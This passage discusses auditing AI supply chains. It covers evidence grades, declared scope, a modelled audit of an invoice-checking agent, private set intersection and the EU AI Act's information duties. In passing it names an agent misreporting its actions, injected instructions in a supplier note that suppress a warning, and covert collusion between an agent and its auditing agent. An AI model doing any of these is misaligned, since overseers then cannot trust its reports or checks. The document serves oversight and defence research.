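Neumann and Singh use the word *cascade* for the way effects accumulate as components pass data to one another. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells their company's mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service classifies the case as a crisis and triggers an intervention plan, and a language model writes a reply to match. The company ends up with a formal report about what may have been a moment of stress. An auditor who tested the database, the classifier and the language model separately might find nothing wrong.

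The cascade can be described in two ways. The *component cascade* describes what each part does to the data or to the model's behaviour. A part can add information, change how the model processes it, adapt the result to a user, block something, or alter the presentation. The *stakeholder cascade* describes who controls each part. The text that reaches a model may combine the platform's rules, the application developer's instructions, a user's stored preferences and the user's message. If the reply is harmful, it can be hard to tell whose text caused it.

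Agents make auditing harder because they can choose tools while they work, so the organisations involved may differ from run to run. An auditor may then not know whose logs to request unless the organisations share a trace identifier.

Neumann and Singh reviewed existing audits of language models and found two main approaches. Some auditors test the model, or vary one component, such as a safety filter, and leave the rest unchanged. Others test the finished application and treat its interior as a single unit. Audits of the model can miss faults that arise only in combination, while audits of the application may detect a fault without revealing its cause. Neumann and Singh ask auditors to examine the connections as well:

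- how data changes at each point where one component passes it to another;
- how the system behaves under different configurations;
- whether safety components still work when other components are present;
- which instructions override which;
- how people at each organisation configure and interpret the parts they manage.

These are directions for research rather than a finished procedure, and the paper doesn't measure how many faults current audits miss. It also overstates its case by claiming that all supply chains have inseparable interactions, since it concedes elsewhere that auditors can examine some components individually. Whether they can depends partly on the design. If the writer has a contract to keep every label, and someone has checked it, an auditor doesn't need to study all of the writer's possible effects on the sender.

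More disclosure can also create risks. Neumann and Singh note that publishing safety instructions could help attackers get around them, so they suggest selective disclosure.

### Who could have altered a record

An auditor who obtains another company's log still has to decide how far to trust it. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 according to who could change it without detection.

| Grade | Evidence | Tampering that could go unnoticed |
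|---|---|---|
| 0 | the agent's own account | the agent misreports what it did |
| 1 | logs that the provider controls | the operator, host or provider rewrites the log |
| 2 | signed records in a log whose fingerprint an outside witness holds | the provider invents a record before signing it |
| 3 | records from attested execution | someone compromises the protected hardware |

In *attested execution*, a program runs in a protected part of a computer, and the hardware signs a report that identifies the program's code and configuration. To accept a record at grade 3, the auditor carries out these checks:

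1. Compare the hardware's report with the published fingerprint of the agent's code and configuration.
2. Confirm that the key used for signing records belongs to that code.
3. Verify the record's signature and its place in the witnessed log.
4. Confirm that later versions of the log only add entries and never change old ones.

Attestation proves which code ran, but the code may still have behaved badly. An audit's evidence grade is the lowest grade among the records that its conclusion depends on. If the office's labels have grade 3 and the mail service's delivery log has grade 1, a verdict about breaches that depends on both has grade 1.

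Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade audits on who controls the auditor and how many technical components the auditor shares with the audited system. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a supplier refuses to disclose which model it uses, the grade for separate components can't exceed 1, because the auditor may unknowingly be using the same model.

### What a record covers

A record can be authentic and still cover only part of what happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask that every record supporting a conclusion come with a *declared scope*, a statement of whether the observation finished, which population the record came from, and what the observer left out and why. Without this declaration, a record can support conclusions only about the part that someone observed.

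Certisyn, a company that provides verification infrastructure, took fingerprints of the content at 3,413 public addresses, in 4,734 observations. It excluded 82 addresses because its tool may have read only part of the content. For 74 of them, the tool had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its reading limit. The other eight were compressed files that the tool had cut off at the same limit. A fingerprint of the first eight megabytes can be correct, signed and witnessed, but it will stay the same if someone changes the rest of the file.

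The second measurement concerns 298 pages whose fingerprints changed between observations. Of these, 294 kept the same number of bytes, so a check that compared only length would have missed almost 99% of the changes, even if the length records were authentic.

Certisyn measured its own system and has a commercial interest in such checks. The figures also concern public web addresses, so they do not indicate how often the logs of AI agents are incomplete. They do show that protecting a record better against tampering cannot add what was never observed.

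In the mail example, the mail service might declare that its log covers every message sent through its main server in March but omits messages from a mobile app. If the log contains no breach, the auditor can certify the main server for March, but not the whole system. The declaration may be false, so the auditor should compare it with another source, such as the number of drafts that the model developer delivered.

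### A modelled audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated how well different audits would perform under their grading system. Their example is an agent that checks purchase orders and invoices. They consider four faults: hidden instructions in a supplier's note that suppress a warning, a duplicate invoice with a different payee, an operator who rewrites the log, and secret coordination between the agent and the auditor's agent.

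In the case labelled "conventional internal audit", a team from the same organisation uses a second agent built on the same family of models and reads the provider's logs. Of the faults the first agent missed, this audit would find and report 5.9% of those in the two classes that the logs can reveal, and none of those in the other two.

The 5.9% follows from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from observing any audit. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a common cause. Under their common-cause model, the second agent then catches about 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed. They also assume that the team reports 60% of what the agent finds:

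$$0.6 \times 0.099 \approx 0.059$$

Out of 1,000 missed faults, the second agent would catch 99 and the team would report 59 of those 99. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the common-cause share from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%, the percentage of missed faults reported ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model leaves out false alarms and any faults the human team finds on its own.

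An outside firm would do little better if it used the same family of models. Even with tamper-evident records, it would report only 8.9% of the faults in its weakest classes. An internal team with a different technical basis and attested records would report at least 51.6%. This gap mostly comes from the chosen catch rates, which are almost nine times higher for an auditor with separate components.

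As Ghanem and Al-Bander say, the zero for the other two classes does not depend on the chosen percentages, but it does depend on the assumption that provider logs can never reveal those faults. When several organisations keep records, one company's log may reveal changes in another's. For instance, if the mail service deleted a delivery from its log, the recipient's mail server might still have a record of it.

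### Giving one auditor every log

The simplest way to combine private records is to give them all to one party that every company trusts. CSIRO's *Global View Auditor*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, describes a software component with this role. The auditor collects data from several AI systems, looks for discrepancies and helps establish who is liable after an accident. If two self-driving cars collide, for example, their records of the scene may conflict. The auditor can also warn a running system whose perception appears to be wrong.

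In the mail example, the auditor has to apply the company's rule as well as look for discrepancies, because a confidential label and an outside delivery don't contradict each other.

The auditor learns the contents of both logs, including everything unrelated to a breach, but can give the companies only the verdict. The companies have to trust the auditor to keep the logs secret and apply the rule correctly. The auditor has to trust them to submit complete and genuine records, unless the evidence grades and declared scopes can be checked independently. CSIRO lists slower processing as the drawback of this design. A second drawback is that anyone who broke into the auditor's archive would obtain every company's records.

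An auditor with all the logs can follow up unexpected clues. For example, if a confidential document reached an outsider, the auditor can check the model developer's log to see whether the writer removed a warning.

### Comparing two lists privately

*Private set intersection* is a cryptographic method for finding the items that two lists share without revealing the rest. Suppose the office's confidential documents are numbers 3, 7 and 12, and the mail service sent drafts of documents 5, 7 and 20 to outsiders. One version of the method works as follows:

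1. Both companies use the same public formula to turn each document number into a starting number $h$.
2. The office chooses a secret number $a$, and the mail service chooses a secret number $b$.
3. The office raises each of its starting numbers to the power $a$, divides by an agreed prime number $p$, and sends the remainders to the mail service.
4. The mail service raises these remainders to the power $b$, again keeps only the remainders after dividing by $p$, and returns them in the same order. It also sends its own starting numbers raised to the power $b$ in the same way.
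5. The office raises the mail service's numbers to the power $a$, takes remainders and looks for matches.

The order in which the companies apply their secrets makes no difference:

$$(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a = h^{ab} \pmod p$$

A document on both lists therefore ends up as the same number in each. The table uses $p=23$, $a=3$ and $b=5$. For document 7, the starting number is 9, and $9^3 = 729$ leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23.

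| List | Document | Starting number | After the owner's secret | After both secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 3 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Office | 7 | 9 | 16 | **6** |
| Office | 12 | 13 | 12 | 18 |
| Mail service | 5 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Mail service | 7 | 9 | 8 | **6** |
| Mail service | 20 | 8 | 16 | 2 |

The comparison uses only the last column. The number 6 appears on both lists, so the office learns that a draft of document 7 went to an outsider. It also learns that the mail service's list has three items, but not what the other two are. The mail service learns only the length of the office's list. If the mail service shuffles the numbers before returning them, the office learns how many documents the lists share but not which ones.

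With numbers this small, anyone could find the secrets by trying every possibility, so real systems use far larger numbers. The secrets are necessary because document numbers are easy to guess. If the office sent ordinary fingerprints of its document numbers, the mail service could calculate the fingerprint of every number in the catalogue and look for matches.

No third party sees the lists, but the companies have to trust each other to enter them honestly. If the mail service leaves out document 7, the comparison finds no breach and gives no sign of the omission. The office could also cheat by entering the whole catalogue, which would reveal every document on the mail service's list. To prevent both problems, each company could have its own auditor certify its list against its logs, and each auditor would need access to only that company's records.

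The method also depends on every draft carrying its document's number, and it answers only the question that the companies agreed on.

### Legal duties to share information

The European Union's AI Act includes duties to share information along the supply chain. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended several of them. The amendments appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and were to take effect three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Act also covers companies outside the EU that supply AI systems or general-purpose models within it, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

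Two of the amended duties concern *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes remote biometric identification and some safety components. An ordinary office mail assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

- **When another company becomes the provider.** This can happen if a company changes an existing system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing where this is relevant to compliance. The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly ruled out such a change.
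- **When a supplier contributes a part.** The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model, tool or other component must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

The amendments add fines for breaching either duty, but the duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had a separate duty to give documentation to companies that build systems on them, with an exemption for some open-source models.

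These duties give information to the company that builds the system, not to an independent auditor. Documentation and test access can help that company understand a component but do not provide a record of every run. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that the Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically but will not require the logs to be tamper-evident.

Regulators have stronger powers, but the Act divides supervision between them. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models. Its AI Office also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and systems built on a general-purpose model if the same corporate group developed both, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and regulated products. National authorities supervise most other systems, including their use by unrelated companies. If the office, the model developer and the mail service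 are separate companies, different regulators may therefore oversee their records.

Within its jurisdiction, the AI Office can order companies to explain their systems and retain data, inspect their premises, copy records and appoint outside auditors. Regulators must cooperate, and a national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office has four months to say whether it will act. An investigation could bring many of the records together, but none of these provisions gives one auditor routine access to the combined records. A company that wants its auditor to have that access would need to write it into its contracts with every supplier.
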